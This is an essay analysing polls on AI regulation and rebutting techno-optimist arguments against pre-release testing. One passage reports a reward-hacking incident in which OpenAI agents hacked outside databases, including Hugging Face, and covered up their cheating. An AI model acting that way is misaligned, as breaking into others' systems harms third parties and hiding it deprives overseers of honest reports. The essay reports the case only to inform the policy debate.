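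"Light-touch oversight" is a better statement of the libertarian view. Companies would mostly test their own models, and the government would step in mainly after problems occurred. The introduction to the question offering this option warned that too much regulation could create red tape and slow innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's results, 20% chose the light touch, including 24% of Republicans, compared with 8% for "no regulation." More than three times as many people chose formal review as chose the light touch, although the comparison with new drugs may have raised its support.

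Pollsters unconnected to the institute have found similar numbers. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 25% of respondents favoured "minimal regulation to promote innovation," while 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, about one voter in ten thought nobody should regulate AI. The 8% is therefore a fair estimate of how many people want no regulation, but more people, perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the public, lean towards the opponents' side.

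### The sponsor and its panel

The AI Policy Institute wants regulation and publicises its polls to support that aim, as in a release headed *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026). As evidence that its volunteer panel is sound, the institute cites a 2023 check in which it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word. It says the results "tracked closely" but gives no figures. Because YouGov used the same wording, the check tested the panel but not the questions.

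The main results could hold even if the sample were quite biased. About 22 in every 100 voters would have to switch from standards to the ban for the two to tie, which is far more than the average error Pew found in opt-in samples. The data-centre result is less secure, because a shift of fewer than five in 100 would produce a tie.

The institute's age results are more doubtful. It found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. But a random-sample survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those 60 and older. Both results could be right, because the questions differ and older people do worry more about catastrophes in some surveys. However, the institute surveyed only 215 voters under 35, so its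 result for that group is weak evidence.

### Is the public stricter than the moderate position?

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults conducted in late September 2026, 64% said AI is moving too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. In February, 63% had said it was moving too fast in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

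The figure was probably lower a few years ago. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents in 2023 thought AI development was too fast. But it also cites a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% preferred slowing AI down, so question wording can shift results by as much as the apparent change over time.

Republicans may have become less worried about the pace of AI during the summer. Around the start of June, a poll for The Economist by YouGov (2026) found that 66% of them thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, about half said so in an AP-NORC poll. President Trump spoke out against a slowdown between the two polls. The polls used different questions and samples, though, so the fall may not be real.

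People can think AI is moving too fast and still want no more than the moderate position, because compulsory testing would slow AI down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that asked more directly about the pace of AI. Respondents generally preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down too.

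AP-NORC also asked what the government should prioritise. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten people wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. About half considered promoting innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between innovation and human control. The ranking still matters because opponents of regulation rely heavily on arguments about innovation and China, and both goals ranked well below human control.

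The best evidence that the public wants something stricter comes from a campaign for a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports that the group also released a poll of 2,000 adults alongside the statement, and 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI.

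That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents rated each approach on its own and some of them seem to have approved of nearly everything. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% of the same people supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% must have supported both. Those answers can be consistent, since a person could want a pause first and slow development later. But Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full report, shows that 52% of people working in AI supported unrestricted development, even though heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group.

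The poll also made people choose one position on superhuman AI, meaning systems far better than the best humans at almost all mental work. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop it, 34% said developers should go ahead only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, claimed in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that people find the race to superintelligence "unacceptable." The poll supports him if he means the race as companies now run it, but about a third of the public would accept superhuman AI if it were first confirmed to be controllable and safe.

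This 64% is three times the 21% who chose a ban over standards in June 2026. The main reason is probably that the two bans cover different things. The AI Policy Institute's version would have stopped the next ordinary improvement to a chatbot, while the Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI. A voter can want binding standards for ordinary improvements and a ban on superhuman AI. On superhuman AI, much of the public appears to be stricter than people who ask only for testing and disclosure, but close to those moderates who would require proof that it can be controlled before anyone builds it.

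## A seven-country study and the reasons for agreement

Americans might favour AI rules for reasons specific to the United States, such as its shortage of federal rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) examined whether people elsewhere favour them too. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries: Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

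### How the experiment works

Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose the proposal they preferred from each pair and then rated both.

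This was a conjoint experiment, in which a computer assigned the features of each proposal at random. In an ordinary poll, people may back a government safety rule because they want safety or because they want the government in charge, and the pollster can't tell which. Here, proposals aimed at safety were no more likely than those aimed at innovation to come from a government or to apply internationally. If respondents chose the safety proposals more often, the purpose must have made the difference.

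The main measure is the marginal mean,

MM(*l*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *l*],

where *X* is a feature such as the purpose, *l* is one of its two values, and *Y* is 1 if the respondent chose the proposal and 0 if not. In plain terms, it is the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose. If people ignored a feature, both of its values would score about 0.5.

Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points, from about 44% to about 56%. The other preferences were much weaker, with government authorship and international scope each adding 2.9 points.

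The 56% understates how many people preferred safety. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the purpose couldn't affect the choice and the average had to be 50%. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed, then 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.5625, so *p* is about 0.61. The same calculation for the United States alone gives about 65%, well below the 80% who chose rules in Gallup's poll. Part of the difference is that people with no opinion had to pick a proposal because they couldn't answer "unsure", and some people will have picked a proposal for its other features.

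### Where the countries differ

The table gives each country's average agreement that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7, and the size of each preference in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned the other way. An asterisk marks a preference too small to distinguish from zero at the 95% confidence level.

| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
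|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 5.59 | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 5.28 | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The preference for safety is large in the three richest countries and very small in China and India. The paper's main text describes only China's result as statistically insignificant, but its supplement reports that India's also fell just short of significance. The study therefore does not show that people everywhere put safety first.

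China had the highest agreement that AI requires regulation but almost no preference for safety over innovation. Someone who wants AI regulated may want the state to steer and promote the technology rather than restrain developers. Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal more highly than people elsewhere, so their high agreement may partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings.

Preferences about who should write the rules also varied by use and country. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms for workplace AI, but they preferred governments by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is less well equipped to govern complicated technology. This is plausible, but two countries, Brazil and South Africa,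 are limited evidence for it.

The survey company, Dynata, recruits volunteers online, and about 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources. Excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger. Respondents also chose the first proposal 56% of the time, about as often as they chose safety proposals. Random assignment cancels out the effect of this habit, but the habit suggests that many of the choices took little thought.

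A more important limitation is that no proposal mentioned frontier models, testing before release, disclosure or shutdown. The experiment supports the general priority behind the moderate position, at least in five of the seven countries, but it can't show whether people in those countries would accept its specific requirements.

### Who supports regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg also looked at who agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. After allowing for country, age, education, income and several attitudes, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The most educated scored 0.66 higher than the least educated, and people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 higher than those under 35.

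Respondents who knew more about AI also tended to support regulation more. The survey asked them to pick out an AI application (face recognition), an AI company (Anthropic) and a feared consequence of AI (deepfakes). Support for regulation was 0.26 points higher among the 23% who got all three right than among everyone else. This counts against the idea that people want regulation because they don't know what AI is. But careless respondents would tend to get the quiz wrong and give weaker or more random answers about regulation, so some of the link may reflect attention rather than knowledge. The researchers also had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, which is another reason to treat the result as tentative.

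Left-right ideology made no significant difference, which seems odd given the party gaps in American polls. This is probably because the study measured ideology, which is different from party loyalty, with three questions about economics: income equality, public ownership, and whether governments or individuals should provide for people.

Another study outside the United States did find a political divide. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews from June 2023 with 1,506 randomly selected people in Germany. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on which parties people intended to vote for and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI law was adequate. The interviews predate most of the recent advances in AI, so the exact pattern may have changed.

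Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a model in which arrows between answers show which ones depend on which. The arrows don't necessarily represent causes. The researchers ruled out some directions beforehand, for example by not letting opinions about AI influence a person's politics. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the direction of those arrows came from the researchers, not the data. A single survey can show that two opinions go together, but showing that one produces the other takes an experiment, or at least repeated interviews with the same people.

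### Fear of what AI might do

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that people think AI is dangerous. The Pulse of NH reports that in the October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 American adults, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it. Two-thirds of respondents also said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

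Fear of hacking may be the main reason people wanted more regulation. Majorities in every party rated hacking a high risk, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only three months earlier. Fear of extinction can't be the main reason. One-third of respondents called extinction a high risk, so at least half of those who wanted more regulation did not.

Safety testing would do little about many of people's common fears about AI. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* that 70% of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and nearly two-thirds thought it would worsen education. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon, for example, doesn't protect jobs. Such fears could still make people welcome almost any restraint on AI companies, and CBS News found that worry about jobs was especially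 pronounced among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. If so, some of the support for safety rules comes from a desire for protection against other harms, and it might fade when people notice that the rules don't provide it.

The seven-country data only partly support the risk explanation. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. But the simple correlation between seeing AI as a risk and wanting regulation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in support. In most of the seven countries, people leaned towards seeing AI as an opportunity but still thought it required regulation. Fear seems to increase support for rules, but people can support them without it.

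Even that goes slightly beyond the evidence, because people's fears were not randomly assigned. A generally cautious person would probably worry about AI and also favour rules for it, even if neither opinion caused the other. To test the explanation properly, a pollster could have half the sample read about a real AI incident before asking everyone about regulation.

### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear power

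Perhaps people treat AI like other products that can kill. They don't expect to take a medicine that only its maker has declared safe, or to board a new type of aircraft that no authority has certified. On this view, testing a powerful AI model is an ordinary precaution, and the companies are asking for an exception to it.

There is little evidence that people reason this way, although the argument is appealing. The seven-country questionnaire had no questions about medicines or aircraft. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, a question that compared AI review to drug approval drew 68% support, in the middle of the range for its questions about oversight. If the comparison explained much of the support, one might expect mentioning it to raise support more, though people who already think of AI this way would not need the reminder.

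The comparison also doesn't explain why Gallup's respondents preferred to have independent experts test AI. Government agencies approve medicines and certify aircraft, so people who applied the same model to AI should want a government agency to test it.

Lundgren and Tallberg instead compare AI to nuclear energy, where earlier research found that opinion about regulation responded strongly to perceived risks and major events. This is closer to the fear explanation than to the one about familiar precautions. It also implies that support for AI rules could rise a lot after an accident and fall a lot after several quiet years.

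### Distrust of the companies

A third explanation is that people don't believe AI companies will police themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of 5,119 adults in a random-sample survey in February 2026 had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence (Pew Research Center, 2026, topline). CBS News attributes the call for government restrictions to this distrust.

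In the seven-country study, people who trusted technology companies were no less likely to agree that AI requires regulation. The association was slightly positive but not statistically significant. It was positive and significant in an alternative analysis that only separated people who agreed from everyone else. A person can think well of a company and still want it to follow rules, as most people presumably do with banks and airlines.

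Trust in technology companies did affect who people wanted to write the rules. People with high trust preferred government authority less strongly than people with low trust, though they still leaned slightly towards it. Distrust therefore explains people's choice of regulator better than it explains their wish for regulation.

Americans' views on who should regulate AI are less hostile to the industry than their low confidence in it suggests. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The three government options totalled 61%, but none was more popular than the industry. Women and voters under 30 were among the groups most in favour of going slowly, yet both leaned towards letting the industry monitor its own AI. This is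 evidence against the idea that caution comes mainly from distrust of companies.

According to Fox News, 54% of respondents in May 2026 said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, and 51% said the same of the federal government. Respondents could give responsibility to more than one body. Some may have taken "responsibility" to mean that companies should be in charge, and others that companies should answer for the damage.

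### Rules from a government that people doubt

Americans have even less confidence in the government than in the companies. In the February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 5% had a great deal or quite a bit.

Pew Research Center did not ask in the same survey whether people wanted more rules, so its data can't show how many people both want them and doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively. A rough estimate comes from combining polls. If 67% doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively and about 66% say it isn't doing enough, at least 33% of adults must think both. The polls were eight months apart and asked different questions, so the real minimum could be somewhat higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be near zero.

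The overlap is probably largest among Democrats. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government as a regulator rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The shifts probably went in opposite directions because the White House changed hands between the two surveys. In the October poll, 80% of Democrats said the government was doing too little about AI, so at least 54% of them must have held both opinions, compared with at least 15% of Republicans.

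These views can be consistent, because a person who thinks the government is neglecting AI has good reason to want it to do more and to have little confidence in it. Some of the doubt is about the people in office rather than government itself, but that can't be the full explanation, because 61% of Republicans share the doubt under a Republican president. Changing the party in power might not reduce it much, since The Pulse of NH reports that 49% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI.

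Opponents of regulation can fairly cite these numbers. If most people expect the government to regulate badly, their support for regulation in principle might not last once an actual agency imposes forms and delays and makes mistakes. This is a serious problem for a system in which officials approve each model, because it depends on their judgment, but it matters much less for a rule that companies must publish their test results. Distrust of government is also not a reason to leave matters to the companies, since very few Americans have much confidence in them.

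### Keeping the technology

People may also find the moderate position unobjectionable because it lets them keep using AI. By February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. According to CBS News, many people also hope AI will lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

If this explanation is right, people who use and like AI should support restraint too, and several results point that way. In Pew Research Center's survey, 61% to 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly, even though most adults under 50 used chatbots and roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over never did. Asian Americans used chatbots far more than other groups and were the only group in which more people expected AI to benefit them personally than to harm them (41% against 20%). About six in ten of them still thought it was advancing too quickly.

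People who think AI is moving too fast may not want rules, but the October poll asked about regulation directly. Half of Americans said AI was good for them personally and two-thirds wanted the government to do more to regulate it, so at least 16% held both views. Among Republicans, 51% said AI was good for society and 54% wanted more regulation. The seven-country study found a similar pattern in China, where respondents were the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to agree that it requires regulation.

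All this shows that people can like AI and still want it regulated, but not that they accept the rules because they get to keep the technology. The best evidence for this explanation is the June survey, in which standards beat a temporary ban by 45 points. But about half of adults don't use chatbots, and two-thirds of those non-users think they are unlikely to start within a year. The explanation fits them less well because they would give up little under a ban, at least on chatbots.

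### Whether people see a cost

People may support safety rules because nobody has told them about the drawbacks. This is the explanation most damaging to the moderate position. The seven-country experiment can't rule it out, because both proposals in every pair were regulations and neither came with a higher price, a delay or a lost benefit.

Gallup's question mentioned slower development, and Change Research's mentioned losing the lead in AI to China. Swartz adds that Change Research had found a similar majority in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities still supported rules when the question named a drawback, but the results don't show how much the drawback reduced support, because neither pollster describes a comparison group that was asked the same question without it.

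A conjoint experiment could measure this by adding the cost as a fourth feature. Suppose that proposals also differed in how many years they would delay new medical treatments. Researchers could then divide the effect of safety by the effect of one year's delay:

years of delay people would accept = *β*(safety) / |*β*(one year's delay)|.

The safety effect in the seven-country study was 12.5 points. If each year of delay made people 5 points less likely to choose a proposal (an invented figure), the average respondent would accept two and a half years of delay in exchange for safety. If each year made them 25 points less likely to choose it, they would accept six months. Either result would be consistent with the large majorities in existing polls, but the implications for policy would be very different.

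There is indirect evidence that people think they would lose little if AI arrived later. In the October poll, only 20% of Americans saw a big chance of AI making people more productive, and only 13% saw a big chance of it creating many new jobs.

People who have more to gain from AI seem less willing to put safety first. In the seven-country study, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. It was also weakest in China and India, where Lundgren and Tallberg suggest people may care more about growth driven by technology. These results compare different groups of people and don't test how someone responds to learning about a drawback. The well-off group also preferred government authority over firms more strongly than others did, so it was not opposed to regulation in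 general.

Techno-optimists argue that caution does great harm precisely because people don't see the harm. A patient can blame a regulator for a harmful drug, but nobody can point to the treatment that would have existed if AI had developed faster. If the techno-optimists are right, describing this harm accurately would reduce support for safety rules, though we can't tell from these surveys by how much.

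## The techno-optimist essays of 2023

Techno-optimists in this debate hold that faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that restraining it does more harm than good. Marc Andreessen gave this view its best-known form in two essays. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). That October, he extended the case from AI to technology in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023).

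Others had already argued along similar lines. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has spent years defending permissionless innovation, and the founders of effective accelerationism published their own case for speed in 2022. All of them oppose prior restraint, meaning rules that make developers get permission or show that a product is safe before they release it. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

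1. Technology is the chief source of human welfare.
2. Delaying a useful technology therefore costs lives.
3. The catastrophes people fear from AI are speculative.
4. Society can correct the real harms after they appear.
5. So prior restraint costs more than it saves.

No single text presents the argument this way. Andreessen writes mostly about the benefits of technology, and Thierer about the harm done by presuming that new technology is dangerous.

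### Guilty or innocent by default

Thierer thinks the most important choice is the legal default. The R Street Institute, summarizing one of his studies, says the precautionary principle treats an innovation as guilty until proven innocent, while permissionless innovation does the opposite. The default matters most when nobody can prove whether an innovation is safe or harmful, which is roughly the situation with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

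In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer compares the two principles to a red light and a green light but accepts that many hybrids lie between them. The moderate safety position is one of these hybrids, because it requires a company to test its model and publish the results but not to prove that the model is harmless.

Andreessen ignores the hybrids when he writes that the precautionary principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire." That might be true of a rule that demanded proof of safety, but it is hard to see how a duty to run tests would have stopped people from using fire. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir complain of this kind of treatment in a white paper summarised in Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, saying that some policymakers present precaution as little more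 than Luddism.

### What a delay costs

Andreessen's case for technology starts with growth, which he says in the manifesto has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture about 2% of the value their inventions create, with the rest going to everyone else.

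Most economists would accept the general point. Gans (2024) notes that economists who study innovation usually worry that new technology arrives too slowly, so people who want AI slowed down are asking for an exception. Nordhaus's figure helps explain the economists' worry, because a company that keeps so little of the benefit will invest too little in research.

The same reasoning applies to harm, though. If a company's model causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on other people, so the company will also invest too little in safety. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that markets handle such harms poorly and that the most serious AI risks are of this kind. Nordhaus's estimate is therefore a good reason to fund research, but not to leave safety to the companies.

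Andreessen also claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder." Taken literally, the murder claim would also apply to any investor who backed a video game instead of a vaccine. The claim about delay is more serious, because if AI speeds up the search for cures, some people will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived.

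How many people a delay would harm depends on what the rule delays. A review of next year's frontier model doesn't stop doctors from using this year's, and many medical systems aren't frontier models. New drugs also need clinical trials, however quickly AI designs them. But delays can accumulate. If developers can't start on one generation of models until they have learned from the release of the previous one, a short review of each could eventually put AI years behind. Thierer (2023) makes a similar point in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, arguing that preventing trial and error also prevents people from finding better ways of doing things.

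### Are the catastrophes speculative?

In his June essay, Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error." He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it can't want anything because, like a toaster, it isn't alive.

A machine can get out of control without being alive. In the Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing defenders of technology gave an account of the Hugging Face break-in. They agree with Andreessen that AI has no will of its own, but they explain that training had rewarded the AI agents involved for cheating that went undetected. When OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, the agents hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating. Andreessen's claim that people control AI "like any other technology" was not true of those agents.

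The break-in is much weaker evidence that AI could wipe out humanity. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its standard safeguards and secured the test environment poorly. The two writers also point out that every high-profile incident of this kind has involved models in training or testing, and they see no clear evidence of dangerous misbehaviour in models that companies have released with reasonable safeguards.

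Andreessen's objection about evidence is better. He asks, "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" and complains that safety advocates mostly fail to answer. The question is fair, but testing before release is an attempt to answer it, and the result may be reassuring. His complaint is a stronger argument against banning AI on suspicion than against testing it.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that in 1942 the scientists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article uses the story to argue that people who predict an AI catastrophe should produce strong evidence. But the physicists also checked the risk before the test,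 when the result could still have changed their plans.

Another reason for doubt is that progress in most fields eventually slows down. *AI 2027*, a post hostile to AI safety in the newsletter From the New World, makes this argument using S-curves, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. AI may well follow an S-curve, but we can't tell from its shape how high it will go. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander responds to a similar argument by saying that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last and that at some point one will exceed human intelligence. That is an extrapolation too, though recent progress gives it some support.

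### A worked example

A numerical example helps test the conclusion that prior restraint does more harm than it prevents. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose that new AI models would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that a safety review delays them by three months. The delay costs 250,000 lives. Suppose also that without the review there is some probability, *p*, that AI causes a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and that the review removes a tenth of that danger. The review saves more lives than it costs if

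*p* × 0.1 × 800 million > 250,000,

which is true when *p* is greater than about 0.31%. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, the review saves 80,000 lives on average and isn't worth the delay. If it is 1%, the review saves 800,000 and is clearly worth it.

The other assumptions matter too. The table shows how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the review to break even as each assumption changes on its own.

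| Assumption changed | Lives lost to delay | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | 0.31% |
| AI would save 5 million lives a year | 1.25 million | 1.6% |
| Repeated delays add up to two and a half years | 2.5 million | 3.1% |
| The delay is one week | 19,000 | 0.02% |
| The review removes a hundredth of the danger | 250,000 | 3.1% |

The probability of catastrophe usually decides the result, because people disagree widely about it. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A project that uses AI systems as forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These estimates cover different disasters and periods, but in every row of the table, someone who used Hubinger's number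 would favour the review and someone who used one in ten thousand would reject it.

The review's effectiveness deserves more attention than it gets. Estimating how many lives a review would save means multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the review's effectiveness, so a review that removes none of the danger saves nobody, however great the danger. Supporters of testing therefore need to show that tests find dangerous models and that someone acts on the results.

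Economists have done more serious versions of this calculation. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of national income per head. He also compares AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison suggests that large sacrifices could be reasonable if AI is about as dangerous as he assumes.

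Perhaps nobody can estimate the danger. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, argues that such forecasts don't come from any validated method and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of them. This is a good reason to distrust Hubinger's 10%, but it doesn't help Andreessen much. His conclusion that restraint does more harm than good depends on the danger being small, and a danger nobody can estimate could be large.

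### When nobody can correct the harm

Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell recommended permissionless innovation as the default for AI, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. They wrote in their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, that "problems, if they develop at all, can be addressed later."

This approach has worked well for most software. If an app loses people's photos, the company fixes the fault, a court may award compensation, and other companies learn from the mistake. But it works only if people notice the harm in time, someone can compensate the victims, and the company can withdraw the product. An AI catastrophe might meet none of these conditions. No company could compensate the families of a million dead, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

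The one danger Andreessen accepts in his June essay is that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He answers that existing laws cover these crimes. "Create a bioweapon? That's a crime," he writes. But laws against murder would do little for the victims of an epidemic, and he concedes that preventing such crimes should come first. He proposes using AI for defence, such as protecting computer networks and detecting biological threats. This is sensible, and testing models before release would help, because defenders can prepare better if they know what a new model can do.

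He also points out that earlier panics about electric lighting, cars and radio proved unfounded. That is some reason to be calm about AI, but people can only look back on technologies that didn't wipe them out, so the record would look reassuring even if new technologies could. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem." The Future of Humanity Institute's *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* likewise warns that the most important risks from innovation may not have appeared yet.

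A techno-optimist can correctly reply that deaths from delay are irreversible too, as when a patient dies waiting for a cure. But a society can repeal a bad rule and start catching up, while a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

Andreessen doubts that governments repeal restrictions once they adopt them. "The slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability," he writes, citing his experience of social media, where he says bans on the worst content led to demands for many more. If he is right, bad AI rules could last for decades. But his example concerns speech, and a ban on harmful speech is easier to expand than a duty to test AI models for bioweapons risks. Governments also sometimes remove controls, as the United States did when it deregulated air fares and routes in 1978.

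### Can a tiny risk justify anything?

Reasoning about catastrophes this way carries a serious danger. Once human extinction is a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice looks tolerable, as noted in the Homeland Security News Wire article. If the worked example counted a trillion people who might live in the future instead of 800 million people alive today, the three-month review would be worthwhile even at a one-in-400,000 chance of catastrophe, and so would many far harsher measures.

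Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger promises an enormous reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify paying him. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, warns policymakers against the same mistake with AI.

The same reasoning can also support faster AI development. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the usual argument, since AI might help prevent an asteroid strike or a pandemic. If a tiny chance of extinction justifies any restriction, a tiny chance of preventing it justifies any amount of haste. Enormous stakes therefore don't favour either side without estimates of the probabilities.

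One way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to count only people alive today, as the worked example does. Another is to start with modest precautions, which are worthwhile even without counting an astronomical number of future people. In the table, a one-week review would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were about one in 4,000. So although Pascal's mugging is a strong objection to banning AI because of a remote possibility, it is a weak objection to a short test.

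### The lesson of nuclear power

Techno-optimists' favourite example of the harm caution can do is nuclear power. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that opponents of civilian nuclear power invented the precautionary principle to stop its spread. He calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Thierer cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power in the United States.

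The best version of this argument starts from the fact that coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl. If fear of accidents led countries to burn coal when they could have built reactors, measures that people supported for safety killed a great many people. Hardly anyone noticed, because the victims died of ordinary heart and lung disease.

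Andreessen's history is less convincing. Scholars usually trace the precautionary principle to West German environmental law in the 1970s, where air pollution was a major concern. High construction costs, cheap natural gas and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged American utilities from building reactors, although regulation partly caused the high costs. France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power even though its reactors needed state approval. Requiring permission doesn't always stop a technology, so the regulator's requirements must matter a good deal.

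Nuclear power's good safety record also comes from reactors that governments licensed and inspected. It shows that people overestimated the danger of regulated reactors, not that unregulated ones would have been as safe. An AI company that used the comparison to avoid inspection would be relying on a record achieved under licensing and inspection.

Even so, the example shows that a popular safety rule can be a mistake. The large majorities in the polls are good evidence of what people want, and they give elected governments a reason to act. But most respondents have no special knowledge of whether safety tests work or how much the tests would delay medicine. If the public misjudged nuclear power, it could misjudge AI too. But people could also be underestimating an unfamiliar danger rather than exaggerating it, so the nuclear example can't show which mistake they are making now.

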